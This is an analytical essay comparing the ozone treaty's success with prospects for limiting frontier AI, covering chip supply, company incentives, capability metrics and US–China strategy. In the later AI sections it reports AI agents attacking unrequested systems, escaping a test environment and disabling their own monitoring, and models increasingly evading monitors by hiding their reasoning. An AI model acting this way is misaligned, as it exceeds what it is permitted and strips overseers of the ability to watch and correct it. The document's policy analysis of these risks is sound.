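They call a problem "benign" if each country's own interests lead it towards what is best for all of them. It is "malign" if countries gain by leaving the work to others, or if one country's gain is another's loss. They also consider how well people understand the problem. Separately, they rate the capacity to solve it, which depends on the rules for making decisions, on whether powerful countries want a solution, and on the skill and energy of those leading the talks. High capacity can therefore produce a good outcome even when the problem is malign,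 while a benign problem can drag on if nobody takes the lead.

The outcome has a separate rating, which can use either of two standards. One compares what countries did with what they would probably have done without the regime. The other compares it with what a full solution would require. A regime can do well on the first and badly on the second if it improves a terrible situation but leaves most of the damage in place. Young (2011) warns about weaker definitions of success, because governments can pass all the regulations a treaty requires, and companies can change their behaviour, without solving the problem.

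Miles and his co-authors placed the ozone treaty among four effective regimes. The other three ended the dumping of industrial waste in the North Sea, stopped the dumping of low-level radioactive waste at sea, and managed tuna fishing in the Pacific. As a group, the 14 regimes did better than the researchers' model had predicted, which is a reason to doubt that a problem's difficulty determines whether a regime succeeds.

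But the four effective regimes partly support the critics, since they mostly dealt with small numbers of actors whom governments could easily identify. By 1982, for example, only four countries were still dumping radioactive waste in the Atlantic. Ozone was probably the most demanding of the four. A government can stop dumping by keeping a few ships in port, whereas ending CFC production meant redesigning products that people used all over the world.

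How malign the ozone problem was depended on the country and the year. It was close to benign for the United States, which expected to gain even by acting alone, but more malign between the United States and Europe, and between rich countries and India and China. By the early 1990s, the largest producers were selling substitutes and the problem had become easier, partly because of the treaty.

The ozone treaty still stands out in research beyond these 14 cases. *Effectiveness*, a handbook chapter that surveys the field, concludes that most environmental regimes that scholars have studied had some effect but very rarely, if ever, solved the problem completely. It contrasts the highly successful ozone regime with the climate regime, which it rates as low in effectiveness.

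### Why success rates can mislead

The treaties that researchers study are not a random sample, because governments choose which problems to negotiate about and which texts to sign, and researchers study the treaties for which they can find data. If governments deal with the easiest problems first, the success rate of existing treaties will overstate how well treaties are likely to work on the problems that remain. A low average, like the one in Hoffman's review, would then be even more discouraging.

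Selection can also make a treaty look stronger than it is. Suppose that ten countries already plan to cut their emissions by 30% and join a treaty, while ten others plan to cut by 10% and stay out. The treaty persuades its members to cut by another 5 percentage points. A simple comparison gives:

35% − 10% = 25 percentage points

The treaty caused only 5 of those points. Such a comparison can also understate a treaty's effect if the countries with the worst records are the keenest to join, as may have happened with some human rights treaties. Studies of the UN Convention against Torture disagree even about whether governments torture less or more after signing it.

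Political scientists disagree about how serious this problem is. The best-known dispute concerns an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. Jana von Stein argued that the governments that accepted the rule were mostly those already inclined to follow it. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that this selection is a real problem but disputed her statistical method. They also pointed out that a treaty can "both screen and constrain", attracting the governments most willing to comply and then holding them to their promise. The ozone treaty seems to have done both, since it attracted countries such as the United States that had already begun to cut CFCs, and later changed the plans of China, which had been investing in CFC factories.

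Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, argues that the structure of a problem influences both the rules governments adopt and the results they get. Governments may accept tough penalties only when they expect to comply easily. If so, treaties with penalties would have better records even if the penalties had no effect. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions, for example, may have been acceptable partly because CFCs looked replaceable. Averages across treaties, however many are included, cannot separate the effect of penalties from the effect of an easier problem unless researchers also measure how hard each problem was.

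### Acid rain and the Mediterranean

Specialists can name other successes, though most are partial. The experts GESDA interviewed mentioned the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, the 1982 whaling moratorium, the European agreements on acid rain and the 1976 Barcelona Convention, which protects the Mediterranean. Miles and colleagues, however, judged the acid rain regime to have had mixed results and the other three to be ineffective.

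Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from burning fuel dissolve in clouds, often hundreds of kilometres from where they were released. European and North American governments adopted a general convention on the subject in 1979. The first protocol to limit emissions, agreed in Helsinki in 1985, committed its members to cutting sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Later protocols covered nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, the vapours from fuels and solvents that help to form smog.

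Europe's sulphur emissions fell by well over half in the following decades. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, as power companies switched from coal to gas and eastern Europe's old factories closed. But the protocols seem to have made a difference. Ten years after the agreement on volatile organic compounds, emissions in the countries that had ratified it were 20% lower than in a control group. Hoffman's review was less favourable to the protocol on nitrogen oxides, much of which comes from vehicles.

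The acid rain agreements had only some of the advantages that critics find in the ozone case. Power stations released much of the sulphur, but there were far more of them than CFC producers. No dominant company changed sides, though some governments did. West Germany resisted controls until its own forests appeared to be dying in the early 1980s. Companies could buy cleaner fuel or fit equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, but both were often expensive. Scientists could measure the acid in lakes and estimate how much pollution each country sent to its neighbours. Unlike CFCs, much of this pollution fell within the country that released it, so governments had a domestic reason to cut it.

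The Barcelona Convention dealt with a messier problem, because cities, farms, factories and ships in about twenty countries polluted the Mediterranean, and remedies such as sewage treatment were expensive. Peter Haas, a political scientist who has studied the convention, told GESDA that it "worked pretty well" because pollution stayed roughly constant while the population and economy grew. Haas is comparing this result with one in which pollution kept rising. Compared with a clean sea, constant pollution is a poor result, and governments might have built some of the treatment plants without a treaty. This probably explains part of his disagreement with Miles and colleagues.

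| | Ozone | European acid rain | Mediterranean pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers or sources | Yes | No, although large power stations released much of the sulphur | No |
| Substitutes or other remedies | For some uses in 1987, for most others later | Available, but often expensive | Available, but often expensive |
| Leading company in favour | From 1986 | No, but some governments changed sides | No |
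| Damage that instruments could show | From 1985 | Yes | Partly |
| Result | Production nearly ended | Large cuts, partly due to the treaty | Pollution roughly stable, according to Haas |

Problems with more of these features had better results, as one would expect if the features help. The acid rain case also suggests governments can make substantial progress without a small group of producers or a friendly industry leader. But three cases are too few to show which features matter most, and specialists picked all three because they thought the treaties had worked.

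### From Montreal to Kyoto

In the 1990s, governments applied the lessons of the Montreal Protocol to climate change. Adil Najam told GESDA that his generation saw the ozone treaty as "a kind of Rosetta stone" for effective agreements. In *The Wrong Trousers*, Prins and Rayner (2007) argue that applying its lessons to climate change was a mistake.

The climate treaties have much the same outline as the ozone treaties. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, opened for signature in 1992, set general aims, as the Vienna Convention had done for ozone. The Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997 and required developed countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Each system also had an international body to assess the science. But the ozone treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits, whereas Kyoto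 set no limits for them and no date for limits to begin.

Prins and Rayner credit the ozone treaty with more of this design than it deserves. Before governments met in Vienna, the Barcelona Convention and the acid rain convention had both used a general agreement followed by protocols. They also say that the Ozone Trends Panel advised the ozone negotiators, but the panel's report came out six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Prins and Rayner themselves name two other models for the climate agreements: an American programme in which power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had shown that rivals could agree on verifiable cuts.

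Their central objection is that all three models came from "tame" problems, while climate change is "wicked". The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced this distinction in 1973. A tame problem may be complicated, but people can agree on what it is and recognise when they have solved it. With a wicked problem, such as crime, people define the problem differently depending on the solution they favour, and the work is never finished.

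Grundmann (2018) makes the same argument in *Ozone and climate governance*. He says that governments could either wait or regulate the chemicals that deplete ozone, and that success meant returning chlorine to its earlier level. For climate change, he lists twelve proposed policies, many of them conflicting, that range from nuclear power to vegetarian diets and the abolition of capitalism. He also rejects the idea that a united scientific community drove the ozone agreement and could do the same for the climate, since the treaty came before the most important report on long-term ozone losses. He concludes that people should abandon "loose talk" about learning from Montreal.

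Grundmann is right that fossil fuels are far more central to the economy than CFCs were, but his description of ozone relies heavily on hindsight. In 1985 the United States wanted to ban spray cans and the European Community preferred to limit production capacity, so governments disagreed about the kind of control as well as its strength. He also writes that developing countries played no role in the ozone treaty, which overlooks the bargain with India and China. He allows that ozone could become a wicked problem if the recovery stalled. If he is right about that, "tame" partly describes how well things have gone so far, and people may not be able to tell in advance which kind of problem they face.

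David Victor, who later wrote with Sabel about the ozone treaty, made a more specific criticism of Kyoto in 2001. As Prins and Rayner report, he pointed out that Kyoto measured cuts by Russia and Ukraine from a date before their communist-era industries collapsed. They could therefore sell emission permits for factories that were closing anyway. He also argued that international law is too weak to guarantee the value of permits, because a government can leave a treaty when its obligations become expensive. Both problems come from emissions trading, which the negotiators took mainly from the American sulphur programme, so they are not evidence that the ozone treaty was a bad model.

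Prins and Rayner declared Kyoto a failure before its first target period had begun. The countries that stayed in the protocol later met their combined target, helped by the industrial collapse in eastern Europe and the 2008 financial crisis, but world emissions kept rising. Prins and Rayner cite a calculation that the ozone treaty, as a side effect, may have limited greenhouse warming more than Kyoto would have if every country had fully carried it out.

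### Whether negotiators copied the wrong parts

A defender of the ozone precedent can reply that Kyoto copied the ozone treaty's outline but left out the parts that made it work. Kyoto did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and it had no close equivalent of the expert panels that Sabel and Victor credit with the ozone treaty's success. Maxwell and Briscoe wrote in the year of the Kyoto agreement that Montreal offered lessons, "but not those usually proposed". They advised governments to look for companies that would gain from regulation and to form "coalitions of the green and the greedy".

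The climate negotiators may also have copied the finished ozone treaty instead of the one that governments signed in 1987. According to Prins and Rayner, the ozone case encouraged the belief that a global problem needs the consent of nearly every country, although fewer than twenty produced about 80% of greenhouse gas emissions. Yet the ozone treaty began with about two dozen signatories. But starting with a few countries also has risks. Paterson told GESDA that when the United States, Brazil, China, India and South Africa drafted a climate accord in Copenhagen in 2009, countries left out of the discussion rejected it as illegitimate.

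Prins and Rayner draw another lesson from the failed attempt to ban CFC sprays in 1985. The United States and the Scandinavian countries wanted a protocol on spray cans to accompany the Vienna Convention, but the European Community blocked it. Scientists, companies and campaigners then had two more years to build support, and many participants came to believe the Montreal agreement was stricter as a result. Prins and Rayner wonder whether climate policy would have advanced further if Vice-President Al Gore had not rescued the Kyoto talks at the last minute.

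But the ozone hole was discovered and DuPont changed its position during those two years, so the delay may have helped only because of these events. Taken alone, the ozone case also supports signing a weak agreement rather than holding out for a strong one, since governments did well to accept the weak cuts of 1987 and strengthen them later.

Some of the missing parts would have been hard to copy. Even the ozone treaty does not restrict trade in goods that were made with CFCs but do not contain them, and a climate treaty would mostly have to deal with goods of this kind. A steel beam or a shirt contains none of the carbon dioxide released in making it, so customs officers would need to know how each producer had generated its energy. Negotiators also could not create a fossil fuel producer with DuPont's reasons to support a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe expected the costs of climate policy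 to fall heavily on particular industries, while the benefits would be spread widely.

The reply is therefore only partly convincing. Kyoto's designers did leave out rules that probably mattered, but some of those rules worked for ozone because of the kind of product CFCs were. Kyoto's record also cannot show whether a better copy of the ozone treaty would have succeeded, because Kyoto had both weaker rules and a harder problem. The negotiators of the 1990s had one great success to learn from, and they had to guess which of its features had made it work because all of them had been present together.

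## How far frontier AI shares the features of the ozone case

Frontier AI shares one of the advantages that critics find in the ozone case, because it depends on chips that very few factories can make. In most other respects it looks harder to manage. Its developers depend on income from the product they would have to limit, nobody has a proven safe replacement for it, and the worst failures might be irreversible. But some leading AI companies have admitted the danger sooner than the CFC makers did.

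### Few chip factories, but models that spread

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher notes that Nvidia designs many of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of the key components, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. He speculatively estimates that about three factories produce all the processors. CFCs came from far more plants. If governments could track every chip leaving those factories, they could limit all developers at once, much as a cap on CFC production limited everyone who used refrigerant.

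*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register of chips, checks on buyers, export controls and production quotas. Chips already in use are harder to control. Scher notes that one H100, a common Nvidia chip, draws about as much power as a home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town and is difficult to hide. He is less sure about small clusters. His draft treaty sets its threshold at the equivalent of eight H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000.

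A limit on computing also weakens over time. A kilogram of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone now as it did in 1987, but AI developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Over three years, the time between the Montreal agreement and the London one, that would come to:

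6 × 6 × 6 = 216

A developer could then stay within the limit and still train a model that would have needed 216 times as much computing when governments set the limit. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and restricting research on algorithms. Scher admits that verifying the research restrictions is a weak point of the plan.

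Few companies train frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public ones, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. Scher and his co-authors estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years. An agreement between two governments could therefore cover the frontier at first, but it would have to bring in other countries much faster than the ozone treaty did.

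Models also spread more easily than factories. Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. No government can recall such a model, and people can copy it as often as they like, whereas an old refrigerator leaks its CFCs only once.

Competitors can even learn from a stronger model that its developer keeps private by training their own models on its outputs, a method called distillation. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington sees this as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation probably helps followers catch up more than it helps them overtake, so a limit on the leading models would also slow the companies that learn from them. Governments start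 in a better position than they did with CFCs because the supply of chips is narrow, but they have less time to use that advantage.

### An industry that depends on its product

DuPont earned 2% of its revenue from CFCs, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all of theirs from AI. Google is closer to DuPont because it has a large advertising business to fall back on, though it has also invested heavily in AI.

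Scher compares the CFC market of the 1980s, which he puts at around $10 billion, with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion in August 2025. This sets a year's sales against the price of a whole company, which reflects many years of expected profits, so it exaggerates the difference. But $10 billion also seems too high for the chemicals themselves. The world used about 1.2 million tonnes of CFCs in 1986, and they sold for around $1.50 a kilogram:

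1,200,000,000 kg × $1.50 = $1.8 billion

That is about $5 billion in today's money. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI alone therefore sells about ten times as much as all the world's CFC makers did.

Investors expect far more. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A company with losses that large needs growth to justify what it has already spent. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public.

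Susan Solomon thinks the money at stake may make AI very different from ozone. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, she said chemical companies had no great reason to hold on to CFCs, while AI companies are thinking about "the enormous amounts of money" they could make. She concluded that AI would need more public pressure, but doubted that this pressure would be easy to create, because most people do not understand AI and it is so new that they have little to compare it with. She also stressed that she is not an expert on AI. If anything, her account of the CFC makers strengthens her point, because they resisted regulation for about twelve years over a product that mattered far less to them than AI does to AI companies.

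Solomon's experience suggests that public pressure is not always necessary. She recalled that there was hardly any public demand for the Kigali Amendment, which succeeded because industry wanted it and had a practical alternative. Public indifference to AI would matter less if AI developers also wanted limits.

### Whether any developer resembles DuPont in 1986

By late 2026 the heads of two leading developers were asking for limits. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on common limits,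 and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They said that in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

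DuPont reasoned in much the same way when it sought an international limit that would also bind its foreign competitors. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. DuPont's first offer was also vague.

The two companies' promises also resemble DuPont's less encouraging pledge of 1975 to stop making CFCs if the evidence was strong enough, because all three leave the company to judge the evidence. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

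In his second essay, published in November, Amodei commits Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters (cited in Parekh 2026, *AI*). Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the limits to cost much.

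Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly short. He supposes that, once AI is rapidly improving itself, it might take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a critical level of capability, so the waits would add only 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by taking part in the race, even as it tries to set them an example on safety. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and especially that the company now winning the race should set the pace.

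DuPont's first step in 1986 was modest, so the modest commitments AI companies have made don't rule out the comparison. But DuPont could expect to sell more expensive substitutes, while an AI company that accepts a cap on capability has no obvious replacement to sell. A leading AI company might still profit if expensive safety requirements kept smaller competitors out. It would then have a reason to support rules, though not necessarily the ones that reduce the danger most.

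Amodei also rejects the kind of step DuPont took in 1988. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the DuPont of 1986, but neither has a clear commercial reason to go as far as DuPont eventually did.

### The dispute over perplexity

A common limit needs a common measure. For CFCs, negotiators used ozone depletion potential. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI developers use perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If *p* is the average probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next (strictly, the geometric average), then:

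perplexity = 1 ÷ *p*

A model that gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

Pachocki expects that when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, new abilities will appear that nobody can yet predict (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

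Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. One is that pretraining loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well and can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

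OpenAI's older models show that a lower loss does not always mean a more capable model. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news article on Kaplan's reply, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

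Kaplan also warned that developers could cheat by training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. And if governments or companies limited only pretraining, developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its training exercises contributed to recent incidents.

Davidmanheim adds that perplexity per token is hard to compare between companies. Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1 in 16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct.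 Measuring loss per character instead of per token, for example, would remove the difference.

Cheating is harder to prevent with AI than it was with CFCs. AI developers produce their own perplexity scores and can influence them, whereas no CFC maker could change how much ozone a kilogram of CFC-11 destroyed, and scientists could work that out without the company's help. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers a cap on computing, arguing that a limit on the models themselves would let developers keep improving their algorithms, which could produce a sudden jump in capability when the limit ended.

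No measure can yet do for AI what ozone depletion potential did for CFCs. But competing AI developers are now publishing figures they used to keep secret and discussing how to define a limit, which CFC makers were not doing in the 1970s.

### Whether AI has substitutes

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care whether the refrigerant contained chlorine. Chemists could therefore remove the harmful part and keep the useful part. This is much harder with AI because, as Scher says, the same gains in capability make it both more useful and more dangerous.

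Narrower systems could meet part of the demand. A hospital that wants help reading X-rays does not need a model that can also break into computer networks. But many buyers want one agent for a wide range of office work, and a collection of specialised programs would probably be less convenient and more expensive.

Existing AI is another possible substitute for more powerful AI. The agreement that Scher and his colleagues propose would let people keep using current models but stop the development of more capable ones. Buyers would give up whatever benefits future models might have brought. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who agrees with him will think a long halt sacrifices far more than replacing a refrigerant did.

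The closest equivalent to a new refrigerant would be a general model that is just as capable but reliably does what people intend. Researchers call the challenge of building one the alignment problem. In 1987 chemists knew the leading candidates to replace CFCs and the tests they had to pass, but Scher and his colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that are set automatically during training, and no one can adjust them by hand to give a model a chosen goal.

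Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones of the time. Today's models show many of the relevant problems, and he believes one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The history of CFCs is a reason not to take the industry's word that no alternative exists, since electronics firms found ways to do without DuPont's solvents. Solomon gave another example on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90%, although nobody knew how. The companies called this impossible, but they did it with the catalytic converter, somewhat behind schedule. However, an inspector can measure a car's exhaust, whereas no equally direct test can show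 how a model will behave in situations its developers never tried. A regulator could therefore set a deadline for alignment but be unable to tell whether a company had met it.

### Warnings, monitoring and time

People worried about AI in 2026 can point to real incidents as well as theory. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests after its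 staff had told them that they were in a simulation.

These incidents did little lasting damage, and their meaning is open to dispute, as the cause of the ozone hole was in 1986. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. The company said the agents might have shown "benign" persistence in carrying out a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Amodei is much more alarmed by the earlier attack by a swarm of agents, and fears that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

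Outsiders also find it harder to check the evidence about frontier AI. Any country could measure the ozone overhead, and scientists detected illegal CFC-11 in the air without visiting a factory, but most evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the public three kinds of figures: how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well its staff oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

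Outside assessors can see evidence that they cannot always publish. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that its staff could share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Competition therefore limits what the public can learn even from a company that invites scrutiny.

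Researchers' tools for monitoring AI are also becoming less reliable. In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to do so. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, newer models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute found that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. Ozone measurements, by contrast, became more reliable while governments were negotiating.

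The difference in available time may be even more important. Chlorine accumulated slowly, so the inadequate cuts of 1987 did limited harm before governments replaced them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* distinguishes recoverable catastrophes from existential ones, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People could not learn from an existential failure. Scher and his colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only when models are so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake.

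Nobody knows whether such a failure is possible, or whether smaller failures would give enough warning. Solomon suggests asking how hard it would be to undo a mistake with any given technology. By that test, the most serious AI risk is more like Crutzen's imagined world of bromine than the real ozone problem, because the worst damage could come before anyone understood the danger. Governments that waited for evidence as strong as the Ozone Trends Panel's might act too late.

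### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States expected to benefit from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, but no government has a comparable reason to give up advanced AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rivalry makes binding agreements nearly impossible. The United States and China both see AI as essential to their power. According to the paper, Washington has no incentive to restrict its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and Beijing cannot let outsiders inspect confidential models and training methods.

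According to Amodei's second essay, the White House has since moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has encouraged further cooperation. A hotline does not restrict what either country builds, but the Vienna Convention, which preceded the Montreal Protocol, did not restrict CFC production either.

Scher thinks self-interest could eventually favour a stronger agreement, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy the country that built it along with everyone else. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, give their owner an advantage. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even perfectly aligned AI might be too far beyond human understanding to control.

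The force of Scher's argument depends on how likely governments think such a disaster is. Suppose that a country gains 10 units if it alone builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, while its rival loses 10. If both build it, neither gains an advantage. If anyone's system escapes control, both countries lose 100. With a 5% risk of that, a country that builds alone can expect:

(0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5

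The table gives the expected result for one country in each case, assuming the risk is the same whether one country builds or both do.

| | Rival holds back, 5% risk | Rival builds, 5% risk | Rival holds back, 20% risk | Rival builds, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −14.5 | 0 | −28 |
| Country builds | 4.5 | −5 | −12 | −20 |

At a risk of 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a country does best to do whatever its rival does, which makes the race a coordination game, like the decision to join the ozone treaty once it restricted trade. With these invented payoffs, the change happens at a risk of about 9%. Scher and his colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something will go catastrophically wrong for civilisation. If both governments believed a figure like that, they would have good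 reason to stop together, but each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

Wilkinson and her colleagues think governments may need a crisis before they act, because international rules rarely come from foresight alone. They point to the nuclear safety agreements that followed Chernobyl and the bank regulations that followed the 2008 financial crisis. But a crisis does not guarantee cooperation. COVID-19, another of their examples, produced a disjointed response. They advise governments to prepare draft treaties, technical bodies and emergency contacts in advance.

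The ozone case supports their advice about preparation more clearly than their claim about crises. The Vienna Convention gave governments a process for responding to the ozone hole, but the first spray-can bans came without a crisis, and governments still had time to act after the hole was found. An AI crisis might not leave them that time. Anyone who expects a crisis to force an agreement is assuming that it will be frightening enough to change policy but mild enough to survive.

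### Features that governments could create

Defenders of the precedent can reply that people created some of the ozone case's advantages, including the trade restrictions and, in part, DuPont's support. The table compares the two cases and lists what governments could do about each feature.

| Feature | CFCs in the mid-1980s | Frontier AI in late 2026 | AI compared with CFCs | What governments could do |
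|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Few large companies, many plants | A few chip factories and leading developers, but models spread | Easier for chips, harder for models | Track chips and control their export |
| Industry's interest | A small part of revenue, with substitutes to sell | The main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, though both now propose limits | Harder | Require approval and impose liability |
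| Substitutes | Main candidates known but mostly untested | Current and narrower systems; no proven way to align more capable ones | Harder | Pay for research and set deadlines |
| Measurement | Open to any country, though the cause was uncertain | Many incidents, but companies hold the evidence and monitoring is getting harder | Harder | Give outside evaluators access |
| Time | Slow and reversible damage | Rapid change; the worst failure may be irreversible | Probably harder | Slow development |
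| Governments' interests | The United States gained even by acting alone | Depends on how dangerous leaders think AI is | Unclear | Make compliance easy to verify |

The closest AI equivalent to the ozone treaty's trade restrictions would be for members of an agreement to refuse to sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside it. Scher and his colleagues propose such export controls, along with sanctions, and would give countries that join a share of AI infrastructure. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips more easily than they can tell whether a factory cleaned a circuit board with CFCs. But losing access to foreign chips would have little effect on a country that could make its own, and export controls on chips would not stop people from sharing models over the internet.

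Governments could also make safety more profitable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* contrasts AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where companies compete fiercely but rarely try to win by neglecting safety. They need approval to sell a drug and face large claims if it harms people. Similar rules for AI would reward a developer that could show its model was safe, much as limits on CFCs rewarded companies with a substitute. This would work only if regulators had reliable tests, which again raises the problem of measuring alignment.

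No treaty can create some of these features. Governments can pay for alignment research, but they cannot ensure that it succeeds, and no rule can make an irreversible failure reversible. Governments can create other features, but only after reaching some agreement. The ozone treaty's members had good reason to keep out foreign CFCs anyway, but restricting chips would take sales away from some of the world's most valuable companies, so governments would need to be worried about AI before they would do it.
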